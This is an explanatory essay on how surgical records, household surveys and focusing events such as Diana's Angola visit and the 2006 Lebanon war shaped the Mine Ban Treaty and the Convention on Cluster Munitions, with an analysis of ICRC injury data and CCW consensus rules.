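# Casualty Evidence and Focusing Events Behind the Bans on Landmines and Cluster Munitions

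## The two weapons, the two treaties and the idea of a focusing event

Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, states give up anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near them. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, states give up cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that open and scatter many small explosives over an area. Both weapons go on killing and injuring civilians after a war ends, and doctors, deminers and campaigners spent years documenting these casualties before governments agreed to either ban. Popular accounts nonetheless tend to credit each treaty to one widely seen event, the Mine Ban Treaty to Princess Diana's visit to Angola in January 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions to Israel's heavy use of the weapons in southern Lebanon in August 2006. How much those events added to the evidence also matters in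 debates about artificial intelligence, where some people expect international limits to come from a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

### How the weapons injure people after a war

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge, buried or left on the surface, with a fuze that a person triggers, usually by stepping on it or walking into a tripwire. The Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", according to the text published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS). Mines built for vehicles fall outside the ban. A further clause, reproduced in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, keeps them outside it even when they carry a device that explodes if someone tampers with them.

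Soldiers have to aim and fire most other weapons, but a mine is set off by its victim. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats war wounded and promotes the laws of war, starts its guide to the treaty from that difference. Because no soldier chooses the target, a farmer can set off a mine as easily as an infantryman can, during the war or twenty years later. Armies also forgot where they had laid their mines, as Borrie (2009) points out in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the cluster munition treaty. Borrie is a former diplomat who attended many of the talks, and Norway, which led them, paid for the research. According to the ICRC's *These weapons belong in the past*, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured almost 6,300 people in 2024, nine in ten of them civilians. That total does not separate mines from the rest.

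A cluster munition is a container that opens in the air and releases submunitions, also called bomblets, which are meant to explode on landing or shortly afterwards. The American CBU-24, which US aircraft dropped over Indochina, held between 640 and 670 bomblets, each with 300 steel balls in its casing, so one bomb could throw out up to 200,000 of them. Nobody can aim the individual bomblets, so civilians anywhere in the area are at risk during the attack.

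The danger afterwards comes from duds, submunitions that did not explode as designed but can still explode later. Borrie, drawing on a 2000 ICRC report, describes how this happens in one common family of submunitions, built to pierce armour as well as kill people. A ribbon trails behind the falling submunition, steadies it and arms a simple fuze by turning in the airflow. The impact should then fire the fuze. If the ribbon catches in a tree or the submunition hits the ground at an angle, the fuze may not work, leaving an armed explosive that takes much less force to set off than most mines.

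Even a low failure rate, the share of submunitions that become duds, creates a large problem because each attack releases so many submunitions. One volley from the American Multiple Launch Rocket System consists of twelve rockets carrying 644 submunitions each, which scatter 7,728 submunitions over roughly 20 hectares. A failure rate of 5% leaves about 386 duds, and a rate of 20% leaves more than 1,500.

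In June 1943, in one of the earliest cluster munition attacks, the German air force dropped about 1,000 "butterfly bombs" on the English port of Grimsby. Only around a quarter exploded within half an hour. The ICRC later counted 61 deaths, 47 of them after the raid was over. The delayed explosions were not entirely due to malfunction, since the Germans fitted some butterfly bombs with delay or anti-handling fuzes. The designers of most later types, however, wanted every submunition to explode without delay.

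Mines that injure civilians after a war are working as designed, while submunitions that do so failed to explode when they were used. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions could therefore argue for better fuzes, an argument that was harder to make for mines. At a conference of government experts in Lucerne in 1974, a British delegate assured the others that the bomblets of Britain's new BL-755 would detonate on impact whatever the angle. Later designs added a self-destruct mechanism, a second fuze meant to explode a submunition whose main fuze has failed. Some governments proposed timers for mines too, but while a mine with a timer is live, a civilian can still set it off just as a soldier can.

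### Why governments negotiated outside the CCW

In 1974, Sweden and six other states proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads in a paper that also raised the issue of mines. That decade's talks led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which members attach protocols on particular weapons. One of the original protocols put modest limits on mines, but none dealt with cluster munitions.

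The CCW was the obvious place to do more, but its members decide by consensus, though the treaty never uses the word. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, traced the rule in a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011). Article 8 provides that members adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states had adopted the Convention by consensus. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers back to Article 8, so members rely on custom. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records a statement by the president of that year's review conference that members had never taken a decision by vote. Caughley thought that they could vote on smaller matters, such as which of two drafts to work from, but not on a new protocol. The president establishes whether any member objects, and a single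 objection blocks adoption.

A state that relies on a weapon can use this rule in two ways. One is to stay in the talks until the text requires little of it, which is roughly what happened with mines. CCW members finished revising their mines protocol in May 1996. The revision banned mines that detectors cannot find and scatterable mines that do not destroy or disable themselves, but it let states put off full compliance for nine years. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) recall "widespread dismay" at the result; both worked for the ICRC, which wanted a total ban.

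A state can also stop negotiations before they start, because members agree on the mandate to negotiate by consensus too. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, an account by the campaigning organisation Article 36, reports that 27 states asked for a mandate on cluster munitions in November 2006 and that the United States, with British support, prevented it. States can use this leverage on matters other than weapons. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if members restricted the participation of observers, and the annual meeting went ahead informally.

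Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, concluded in 1996 that the custom of deciding by consensus would defeat any ban on mines, and that the solution was to leave the existing forum. Casey-Maslen describes the resulting Ottawa Process as a freestanding negotiation outside any UN forum. Axworthy closed a conference in Ottawa that October by calling on governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. According to a legal note (United Nations, 2010), Austria's delegation had already brought a draft treaty with it. A "core group" of mostly small and medium-sized states steered the talks.

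Most of the states that came to the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997, had already endorsed the goal of a comprehensive ban. The negotiators could also settle disputes by majority vote, so no state had a veto. *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) treats this voting rule as central to the result. The American delegation wanted exceptions for its minefields in Korea and for explosive devices attached to some of its anti-tank mines, and senior US politicians lobbied hard for both. Few other delegations would support them. The United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty without them. In the CCW, the same objections would have been enough to block it.

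Cluster munitions also moved to a separate process, which Norway announced on the last day of the 2006 CCW conference (17 November, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor). This became the Oslo Process, and 107 states adopted its treaty in May 2008, as Common Dreams (2008) reported.

The drawback of this method is that a state that cannot block a treaty can still stay out of it. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia did not attend the Oslo negotiation on mines. Caughley argues for consensus because a text to which nobody objects should draw in more of the states that make and use the weapon. The rival draft on cluster munitions that the CCW's members considered in 2011 offered that advantage, but it would have banned little beyond weapons more than thirty years old, and they did not adopt it.

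Before either treaty process began, some governments adopted moratoriums, suspending their own use, export or production of a weapon. The United States and France both stopped exporting anti-personnel mines. The UN General Assembly then urged other states to do the same, according to *Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2017), an anniversary history. *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, from Cambodia's mine action centre (CMAC), reports 122 signatures when the Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature.

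| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1992 | The United States suspends exports of anti-personnel mines; France follows in 1993 |
| March 1995 | Belgium bans anti-personnel mines by national law |
| 3 May 1996 | The CCW review conference ends without a ban on mines |
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa conference; Axworthy calls for a treaty within about a year |
| January 1997 | Princess Diana visits Angola |
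| 18 September 1997 | States adopt the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo |
| 3–4 December 1997 | The treaty opens for signature in Ottawa |
| 1 March 1999 | The Mine Ban Treaty enters into force |
| First half of 2006 | Belgium bans cluster munitions; Norway suspends their use |
| July–August 2006 | War between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon |
| 17 November 2006 | Norway announces a process outside the CCW |
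| May 2008 | States adopt the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin |
| 3 December 2008 | The convention opens for signature in Oslo |
| 1 August 2010 | The Convention on Cluster Munitions enters into force |

Diana went to Angola three months after the Ottawa Process began, whereas the Lebanon war came three months before Norway launched the Oslo Process. However, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning timeline places the Belgian ban and the Norwegian moratorium before the war.

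### What makes an event a focusing event

Political scientists call an event that pushes a problem to the top of the policy agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it loosely to disasters, symbols that catch on, and even policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter definition, with five conditions, in *After Disaster* (1997). *During Disaster*, a 2021 paper by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, quotes that definition in full.

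- The event is sudden. An earthquake qualifies; a disease that spreads over months is doubtful, and DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 did not fit.
- It is relatively rare, so that people do not take it for the normal state of affairs.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or see in it the possibility of greater harm to come. A near miss can therefore count.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
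- The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to contain the matter before anyone else hears of it.

Birkland uses the term "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper that revises parts of the earlier theory, adds that the term normally means something the main actors could not have planned for their own advantage. A royal visit to a minefield does not obviously meet this condition. It is closer to what Kingdon calls a powerful symbol, a category that Birkland would drop from the definition of a focusing event.

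Ordinary mine casualties do not qualify as focusing events either. They come one or two at a time, over years, in places that few reporters visit. In Kingdon's scheme, casualty figures are indicators, measurements that show a problem growing, and he thought that governments often don't attend to indicators until something more dramatic happens. On this view, casualty evidence and focusing events have different roles, so it makes little sense to ask which of them really produced a treaty.

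Kingdon's larger model explains why most pushes don't change policy. He pictured policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, conditions compete for attention. The policy stream holds the solutions that specialists have worked out. The politics stream consists of who governs, what interest groups want and what officials take the public mood to be. Policy changes when the three meet in a short "window of opportunity" in which people are paying attention, a workable solution exists and those in power have a motive to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution has to come first. Attention moves on too quickly for anyone to invent one while it lasts, so someone must have one ready, and most windows close before anyone has used them.

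School shootings in the United States are a standard example of events that draw attention but lead to little change, because the two sides flood the debate with competing accounts of the problem. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. For mines, a solution was ready because Austria had drafted a treaty before Diana travelled. For cluster munitions, there was no agreed text in August 2006, but the Mine Ban Treaty offered a model.

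Kingdon's model needs some care when applied to treaties, because he built it from interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, where one legislature can act for the whole country. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. This description fits landmines well, since an official could treat the same mine as a military asset or as a cause of amputations. A treaty, however, requires policy windows to open in many capitals at roughly the same time, and under consensus one determined state can block it. An event that changed minds in forty governments could therefore have produced nothing in the CCW, which works by consensus, but led to a treaty outside it.

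### How to tell whether an event mattered

A claim that an event helped produce a ban should meet three tests: governments changed policy after the event, the people who made the decision cited it, and the change was not already under way.

Both events pass the timing test, which is the easiest. Birkland looked for effects in the two years after an event. States adopted the Mine Ban Treaty eight months after the visit to Angola, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions about 21 months after the fighting in Lebanon stopped. This timing is consistent with the events having helped cause the treaties, but it is weak evidence that they did.

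Citation is better evidence, particularly in records from the time rather than in memoirs, but it can still mislead. Birkland now argues that large events become symbols, to which people on every side attach whatever meaning suits the aims they already had. We therefore learn little from a campaigner who cites Lebanon in support of a ban she had wanted for years, and a good deal more from a minister who had refused a ban, then reversed the policy and named Lebanon as the reason.

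The third test is the hardest and requires examining what governments were doing before the event. Birkland grants that some events only speed up an existing trend, which is still an effect, but a smaller one than popular accounts suggest. More than 40 states already supported a total ban on mines by May 1996, so Diana's visit to Angola cannot explain their position. It might explain why other states joined them, or how quickly, but other explanations would still have to be ruled out. Borrie attributes helpful shifts in British and French policy during 1997 to changes of government in both countries. A British minister who took office that year had a new party programme to carry out, so Diana's photographs were not the only possible influence.

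## What Red Cross surgeons recorded about mine injuries

Nearly five years before Lloyd Axworthy called for a treaty, the *British Medical Journal* published *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (Coupland and Korver, 1991), which described the injuries of 757 people who had survived long enough to reach a surgeon. Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver worked in the medical division of the ICRC, which was then sending surgical teams to 13 hospitals in Asia and Africa. They remarked that medical journals had paid surprisingly little attention to the subject. Army surgeons had published some work on it, but Coupland and Russbach (1994) later complained in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* that this work treated mine injuries only as combat casualties.

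### A year's patients in two hospitals

Coupland and Korver reviewed the records of all patients admitted with mine injuries to two ICRC hospitals in one calendar year, 276 at hospital A and 481 at hospital B. They did not say where the hospitals were because the ICRC must stay neutral between the warring sides. For each patient they noted age and sex, the time between injury and admission, the parts of the body injured, any limb the explosion had torn off and any limb the surgeons removed. They also counted trips to the operating theatre and units of blood.

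ICRC surgeons had already noticed that the wounds fell into groups, depending on how the person had encountered the mine. People who stood on a buried mine had what the paper calls a pattern 1 injury. The blast usually takes off the foot or part of the leg and throws earth and the remains of the foot upwards. A later ICRC report, Coupland's *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, explains why an inexperienced surgeon can misjudge such a wound. The explosion damages muscle further up the leg, but the skin then falls back into position and makes the extent of the damage hard to see.

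Pattern 2 injuries are fragment wounds from a mine that explodes near the victim, often because someone has caught a tripwire. The wounds are scattered and most common in the legs, but the 369 patients in this group also had 290 injuries to the head, neck, chest or abdomen. The explosion rarely severed a limb.

Pattern 3 injuries come from handling a mine. The victims were people clearing mines, people laying them (though patients usually denied doing this) and children who had picked one up. Among 41 patients, explosions tore off 33 hands or parts of arms, and ten had eye injuries. Seven of the 24 patients with this pattern at hospital B were children.

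| | Stood on a buried mine (pattern 1) | Hit by fragments (pattern 2) | Handling a mine (pattern 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 201 | 369 | 41 |
| Average number of operations | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Patients who needed a transfusion | 151 (75%) | 51 (14%) | 5 (12%) |
| Feet or legs lost | 210 | 22 | 1 |
| Hands or arms lost | 12 | 14 | 39 |

The paper gives 74% for the transfusions in the first column, but 151 of 201 is 75%. The other 146 patients had records too sparse or ambiguous to classify. Some of the paper's tables list 149 patients in that group, which would bring the total to 760.

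People who had stood on a mine made up 27% of the patients but two-thirds of those who needed blood. They also had about 40% of the operations, a figure calculated from the averages. These are serious demands on a field hospital. ICRC surgeons cut away all the dead and dirty tissue, leave the wound open for four or five days and then close it, so even an amputation that goes well takes two operations. Blood has to come from donors, and the hospital needs a laboratory to test it for hepatitis and HIV.

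Coupland and Korver used the notes' account of how the accident had happened where there was one, but they could also assign a pattern from the position of the wounds. This weakens the classification, because groups sorted partly by wound position will tend to differ in where their wounds were. The comparison of operations and blood is more reliable, because they did not sort patients by either.

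Surgeons still use the three patterns. In *Pattern of blast injuries. A systematic review*, Neubert, Gaeth and colleagues (2026) examined 12 studies of injuries from mines and unexploded ordnance and found that several relied on these patterns. They criticize such studies because they often report only how many patients had each pattern, without describing the injuries, and do not explain cases that fit none of the patterns. In the 1991 sample, nearly one patient in five fit none of them or had records too poor to classify.

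### How many patients lost both legs

Of the 210 feet or legs lost by people who had stood on a mine, the explosion itself had removed 186. Coupland and Korver wanted to know how often a leg that was injured but still attached had to come off later. They took all the amputations, subtracted those that the explosion had caused, and divided by the number of limbs injured but not torn off:

(210 − 186) / 156 = 24 / 156 ≈ 15%

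The same calculation gives 5% for the legs of patients hit by fragments, (22 − 4) / 398, and 30% for the arms of patients who had been handling a mine, (39 − 33) / 20, though 20 arms are too few for a reliable estimate. Surgeons saved about 85% of the legs injured by a mine underfoot, but these legs were still about three times as likely to need amputation as legs injured by fragments.

Coupland and Korver describe the risk to the second leg and conclude that a patient who has stood on a mine "is usually a bilateral amputee", but their own table doesn't support this. It records 210 lost feet or legs among 201 patients. If every patient lost at least one, then nine of them, or about 4%, lost both. Some patients may have lost neither, and for each of them, one more must have lost both. But for a majority to have lost both, at least 92 of the 201 would have to have lost neither, even though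 the usual injury in this group is the loss of a foot or leg.

The proportion was higher than 4% in later, larger series, but still far below half. *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices* (Smith, Devine and colleagues, 2017) summarises Korver's 1996 analysis of 4,616 ICRC mine patients. Of the 1,077 who lost a leg or part of one, 122 (11%) lost both. Smith and colleagues were comparing mines with the homemade bombs used in Afghanistan. At a military hospital in Kandahar, they followed 100 consecutive patients who had set off such a bomb on foot and lost at least one limb to it. Of these, 65 had lost both legs, so "usually a bilateral amputee" would have been a fair description of those patients. Smith and colleagues write that an ordinary blast mine typically takes one leg.

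The mistake does little to weaken the case against mines, because losing one leg in a poor farming country is bad enough, and Coupland later described the loss of one foot or leg with severe injury to the other. The table is the better source to quote from the 1991 paper on this point.

### Who reached the hospitals, and who did not

Six of the 757 patients (0.8%) died in hospital. This figure understates how often mines kill because, according to Coupland and Korver, people with the worst wounds died on the way. They take the low hospital mortality as confirmation. Of the 733 patients whose time from injury to arrival was recorded, only 81 arrived within six hours, and 213 took more than a day.

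For this reason, some kinds of mine hardly appear in the records. A bounding mine jumps out of the ground and explodes at about waist height, and the person who triggers it almost never survives. Coupland (1997) explains in *Antipersonnel mines* that people who step on a buried blast mine reach surgeons only because the severe injury is concentrated in the limb. The three patterns are therefore patterns among survivors. A hospital may see many amputees and few chest wounds partly because people with chest wounds die before they reach it.

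The sample also underrepresents mild cases, since people with lesser injuries could manage with treatment nearer home. Coupland and Korver left out patients who had discharged themselves against advice, usually because they refused an amputation on cultural or religious grounds; some preferred to die rather than lose a limb. The two were sure there were few such patients but had little information on the number.

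It is even harder to tell from these records how many of the victims were civilians. The ICRC does not ask its patients whether they are fighters, so that nobody can accuse it of collecting military intelligence. Coupland and Korver used age and sex instead, counting women, boys under 16 and men over 50 as non-combatants. That group excluded all men between 16 and 50, including civilians.

| Non-combatants by age and sex | Hospital A | Hospital B |
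|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 12 |
| Men over 50 | 10 | 77 |
| Children under 16 | 7 | 55 |
| Total | 37 of 276 (13%) | 144 of 481 (30%) |

The paper's text gives 30 non-combatants at hospital A, but the entries in its table add up to 37. Twelve of them, about a third, arrived within a 24-hour period after an incident connected with smuggling.

Both percentages are almost certainly too low, because the age rule counts farmers and woodcutters of working age as possible combatants. Coupland's ICRC report cites a study from Cambodia in which only 27% of the injured males were involved in military activities, and the rule would have classed most of the other men as possible combatants. The rule can also err in the other direction, since a boy of 15 may be a fighter, and Coupland and Korver mention rumours that armed groups made children walk ahead of them through mined ground. But there must have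 been fewer such cases than injured farmers and woodcutters.

The gap between 13% and 30% is also hard to interpret. Coupland and Korver read it as a sign that civilians near hospital B ran a greater risk from mines, but those civilians may also have found it easier to get to a hospital. Only 2% of the patients at hospital B were women, and Coupland and Korver suspected that people brought wounded women to the first-aid posts less readily than wounded fighters.

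### The wound database

From January 1991 (July 1990, according to Coupland and Russbach), the ICRC collected similar information on all the war wounded in its own hospitals, whatever the weapon. When a patient left the surgical ward or died, staff filled in a form with the patient's age and sex, the cause of the injury, the time before admission, a standard grading of the wounds, the number of operations, the units of blood, the days in hospital and whether the patient went home without one or both legs. The ICRC wanted the forms only as a guide to how busy its hospitals were, not for research or to support a ban.

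The first hospitals in the system were on the Afghan border in Pakistan, in Kabul, on the Cambodian border in Thailand and on the Sudanese border in Kenya. The database covered 17,414 patients by early 1994 and 27,825 by July 1998. The ICRC maintained it after the Mine Ban Treaty, and Andersson, Muhrbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital Workload for Weapon-Wounded Females*, put the number of patients at more than 56,000.

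The database covered every weapon, so surgeons could compare mines with bullets and shells, which the 1991 study did not allow. *The Effect of Weapons* (Coupland, 1996) made this comparison for patients who reached hospital within 24 hours, so that long journeys would not distort the results.

| | Bullets | Shell, bomb and grenade fragments | All mines | Mines, patients who lost a leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
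| Average days in hospital | 18.1 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 32.3 |
| Average number of operations | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Patients who needed a transfusion | 16% | 14% | 33% | 75% |
| Died in hospital | 4.9% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The first three rows cover only survivors, between 2,300 and 2,650 for each type of weapon. The 765 who had lost a leg to a mine needed about as much surgery and blood as the people in the 1991 study who had stepped on mines. This similarity supports the 1991 findings, since the new figures came from more hospitals and thousands more patients.

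When Coupland repeated the analysis on a larger version of the database, the differences in hospital death rates between bullet, fragment and mine injuries were too small to rule out chance. But mine patients were far more likely to lose a leg or part of one. *Victims of war* (Molde 1998) reports that this happened to 28% of the ICRC's mine patients, compared with 1.6% of those with bullet wounds and 2.4% of those with fragment wounds.

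Most of the published amputation rates agree with Molde's. In Coupland's 1996 figures, 765 of 2,648 surviving mine patients (29%) had lost a leg. Together they had lost 859 legs, so 94 of them (12%) had lost both. In Korver's series, 23% had an amputation. Coupland and Russbach's article is the exception, reporting that 39.3% of 3,264 mine patients lost one leg and 3.4% lost both, or 43% with at least one amputation. The difference is hard to explain, since these analyses drew on overlapping groups of patients. The same article gives hospital mortality as 3.8%, although the 143 deaths it lists would be 4.4%, so its figures need some caution, and an amputation rate of 25% to 30% looks safer.

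Coupland made these comparisons for a legal purpose. International law forbids weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", but nobody had defined that phrase in medical terms. He proposed a set of thresholds, including an average stay of more than a month, more than three operations, and transfusions for more than 20% of survivors. Injuries from buried mines exceeded all of these. But Coupland set the thresholds after seeing the figures, somewhat above the values for bullets and fragments, so mine injuries were almost certain to exceed them.

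The limit for hospital mortality also changed. In 1996 Coupland set it at 7%, above the 6.4% recorded for mine amputees. A group of ICRC experts then developed his paper into a version with a limit of 5%, which Coupland (1998) presents in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*. Mine amputees, now at 6.2%, exceeded that limit, and patients with bullet wounds, at 4.6%, did not. The measurements are useful whatever one thinks of the thresholds, but they could not by themselves establish how much suffering is excessive.

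### What the hospital records could not measure

A larger database did not remove the bias in who reached hospital. In Coupland's 1996 figures, 3.9% of mine patients died in hospital, against 0.8% in the 1991 study. A likely explanation is that the database included Kabul, where people wounded inside the city usually reached a hospital within an hour. Some of them would have died on the way if they had needed to travel to a hospital across the border, so better access to surgery can raise a hospital's death rate while saving lives. Coupland's figures cover only people who arrived within a day, but this does not explain the difference. Even if all six deaths in the 1991 study had been among such patients, their death rate would have been little more than 1%.

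The share of civilians changes in the same way. Coupland and Samnegaard (1999), in *Effect of Conventional Weapons on Civilian Injuries*, applied the rule of age and sex to 4,686 mine patients from all the hospitals and classed 31% as civilians. Among the 476 who had reached the Kabul hospital within six hours, the figure was 55%. The form and definition were the same, but the Kabul hospital stood in a besieged city full of civilians, whereas most of the others were across a border from the fighting. Neither figure is the true share of civilians among all mine victims.

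Coupland and Samnegaard thought their data were probably the best available on what weapons do to people in modern wars. They acknowledged that nobody had independently checked the records, that some patients did not know what had injured them, and that some lied about the cause to be admitted.

Coupland thought that well under 10% of the wounded reached an ICRC hospital. This was his judgement as a surgeon who had worked in all of the original hospitals, and he had no count of the victims who never came. By 1997 ICRC hospitals had treated about 15,000 mine patients in ten years, but their records could not show what share of all victims these patients were. The wars concerned would have had 150,000 victims if the share was one in ten, and 300,000 if it was one in twenty.

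Even a complete list of the wounded would not have shown how dangerous the mines were to the people living among them. That requires a rate, the number of casualties divided by the number of people at risk over a given period, and hospitals record only the casualties. In 1992 the number of mine patients at the ICRC's hospitals in Pakistan doubled, from 50 a month to 100, and the proportion of children among them rose from 14% to 25%. Coupland and Russbach attribute the increase to refugees returning home after the communist government in Kabul fell that April, which meant that many more people were walking over ground that was already mined.

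The same difficulty affects a comparison that seems to show the treaty working. Andersson and colleagues found that anti-personnel mines injured 5.4% of the patients at an ICRC hospital in Peshawar between 2009 and 2012. In the early 1990s, the figure for mines in the same area had been 48%. They think the fall probably resulted from the worldwide effort against mines. That effort may well have contributed, but the share of patients injured by mines also falls when bombs and missiles injure more people, as they did in the later war. The figures also come from different hospitals, because the ICRC's earlier hospital in Peshawar closed to new patients in 1993. To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to count the people living in the area and the mine victims among them who never saw a Red Cross surgeon.

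## Counting victims outside the hospital, and the global estimates

Surgeons saw only the victims who reached them, so counting the rest meant looking outside the hospitals. In the early 1990s a few teams tried this, first in Cambodia and later in Mozambique, Afghanistan and Bosnia. Their results apply to the places and times they studied. Campaigners and governments also wanted figures for the whole world, and the two they used most, over 100 million mines in the ground and about 24,000 casualties a year, rested on much weaker evidence.

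### Log books in Cambodia

In March 1991 Eric Stover, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, recruited James Cobey, an American orthopaedic surgeon and epidemiologist, for a trip to Cambodia. They and Rae McGrath, an engineer who had founded the Mines Advisory Group, interviewed soldiers, doctors, relief workers and victims inside the country and along the Thai border. Asia Watch, the Asian division of Human Rights Watch, and Physicians for Human Rights jointly published the findings that September as *The Coward's War* (1991).

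Cobey described his method years later in an interview, Physicians for Human Rights' *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*. He wanted numbers rather than the testimony Stover sought, so he visited government, charity and Red Cross hospitals, talked to nurses and read about two years of surgical log books. He then scaled up his findings using estimates of Cambodia's population and number of hospitals, and calculated that one in every 236 Cambodians had been hospitalised after stepping on a mine.

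This is still a hospital figure, and it assumes that the hospitals Cobey did not visit saw about as many mine victims as those he did. Cobey also does not explain how he turned two years of admissions into a figure for the whole population. According to *Warfare : DANGEROUS GROUND* (1992) in the Los Angeles Times, the report also estimated that Cambodia had 30,000 amputees, with another 5,000 to 6,000 in the camps on the Thai border. Cambodia's population was roughly 8.4 million, so one person in 236 comes to about 35,500. That is close to the combined amputee estimate, so "one in 236" probably describes amputees.

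Cambodia's casualty database suggests that the figure of 35,000 amputees for 1991 is too high, unless the database missed a great many people injured in the 1980s. By 2004 it listed 41,010 people injured since 1979, according to Landmine Monitor's *Landmine-UXO Casualties and Survivor Assistance* (2004). That total includes 13 years of casualties after 1991, as well as people who kept their limbs. Landmine Monitor is the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that pressed for the treaty.

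The report estimated that in 1990 alone at least 6,000 Cambodians lost limbs to mines and almost as many bled to death. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia*, a review of 1991, attributes many of the deaths to a lack of transport or nearby doctors. If the estimate is even roughly right, the log books missed nearly half of the most serious casualties.

The report suggested that this "may be the first war in history" in which mines claimed more victims than any other weapon. Physicians for Human Rights' *Where We Work* later stated this as fact.

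### Asking households

In a household survey, interviewers go door to door in a sample of places and ask whether a mine has killed or injured anyone in the family. They can therefore count people who died before reaching a hospital. Because they also know how many people they have asked about, they can calculate a casualty rate.

*Deaths and injuries caused by land mines in Mozambique* (Ascherio, Biellik and colleagues, 1995) reports on a survey that a medical team from Physicians for Human Rights carried out in March 1994 in Manica province and in Metuchira, a sub-district of neighbouring Sofala province.

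| | Manica | Metuchira |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per 1,000 living people | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| Amputees per 1,000 living people | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Amputees per 100 casualties (calculated) | 40 | 14 |

These rates were several times higher than estimates from hospital data. Of the casualties, 48% had died, a much higher share than in Red Cross hospitals. Civilians made up 68%, and anti-personnel mines had caused 81% of the injuries.

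The last row of the table matters for the global estimates because it shows that the number of amputees is a poor guide to casualties. Metuchira had twice Manica's casualty rate but fewer amputees, so a count of amputees alone would have made it look safer. More of its victims may have died, or its amputees may have moved to towns where they could get an artificial leg. Yet amputees are the easiest victims for hospitals and limb workshops to count.

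Neil Andersson (not the Andersson who studied the Peshawar hospital), Palha da Sousa and Paredes (1995) reported the larger survey in *Social cost of land mines in four countries*. Between May 1994 and March 1995, teams of five to eight interviewers visited 206 communities and collected information on 174,489 people in 32,904 households. In each community they went to every adjoining household until they reached their quota. They also questioned local people about farming and prices, and held group discussions with survivors.

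| | Afghanistan | Bosnia | Cambodia | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 37 | 66 | 38 | 65 |
| Households that mines had driven out or kept from returning | 7% | no separate figure | 22% | 2% |
| Extra farmland they could use if there were no mines | 88–200% | 11% | 135% | 3.6% |
| Households that had tried to remove mines | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |

The households reported 2,100 victims, or 12 per 1,000 people, a rate between the two from Mozambique. A third of the victims had died in the blast, and about one in ten was under 15. Men of working age ran the highest risk, mainly because of activities such as walking to the fields or herding animals. In Bosnia, however, where fighting was still going on, more than half of the incidents happened during military activity, mostly on patrol.

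In Mozambique each blast killed an average of 1.45 people and injured 1.27, so about 53% of the victims died. Ascherio and colleagues found a similar share, 48%, in a different sample, which is a good reason to believe both figures. But only about 40% of the blasts killed anyone, so the fatal ones killed between three and four people each on average. A small charge underfoot seldom kills that many, so some of these blasts were probably caused by loaded trucks setting off anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover.

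Members of households that had tried to move a mine had about four times the usual odds of being a victim, although the victim was usually not the person who had touched the mine. Andersson and colleagues hoped to use this finding in warning campaigns, but acknowledged that something else might explain it. An obvious possibility is that households that tried to move mines were more likely to live near them.

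The survey also measured economic losses that surgeons could not have seen. Cambodian households farmed 4,904 hectares and said that mines kept them off another 6,608. Among victims, 61% in Cambodia and well over 80% in Afghanistan had gone into debt to pay for treatment.

In Afghanistan the interviewers could work only in provinces that were easy to reach, and Andersson and colleagues warned against treating any country's results as a complete national picture. People may have exaggerated their losses, perhaps in the hope of aid, but a survey also misses families that a mine killed or drove away. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, such as the number of animals lost, which is 54,554 in the summary and 57,339 in the text.

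### How the risk changes when fighting ends

Both surveys counted everyone a mine had ever hurt, so they measured an accumulated toll rather than the yearly risk, which can change quickly. Andersson and colleagues counted 195 casualties from 1980 to 1983 and 610 from 1990 to 1993 in their Afghan, Cambodian and Mozambican samples. They say the rate "more than doubled", though these counts more than tripled. Some of the increase may be due to underreporting of older accidents, because families forget them or scatter, leaving nobody to report them.

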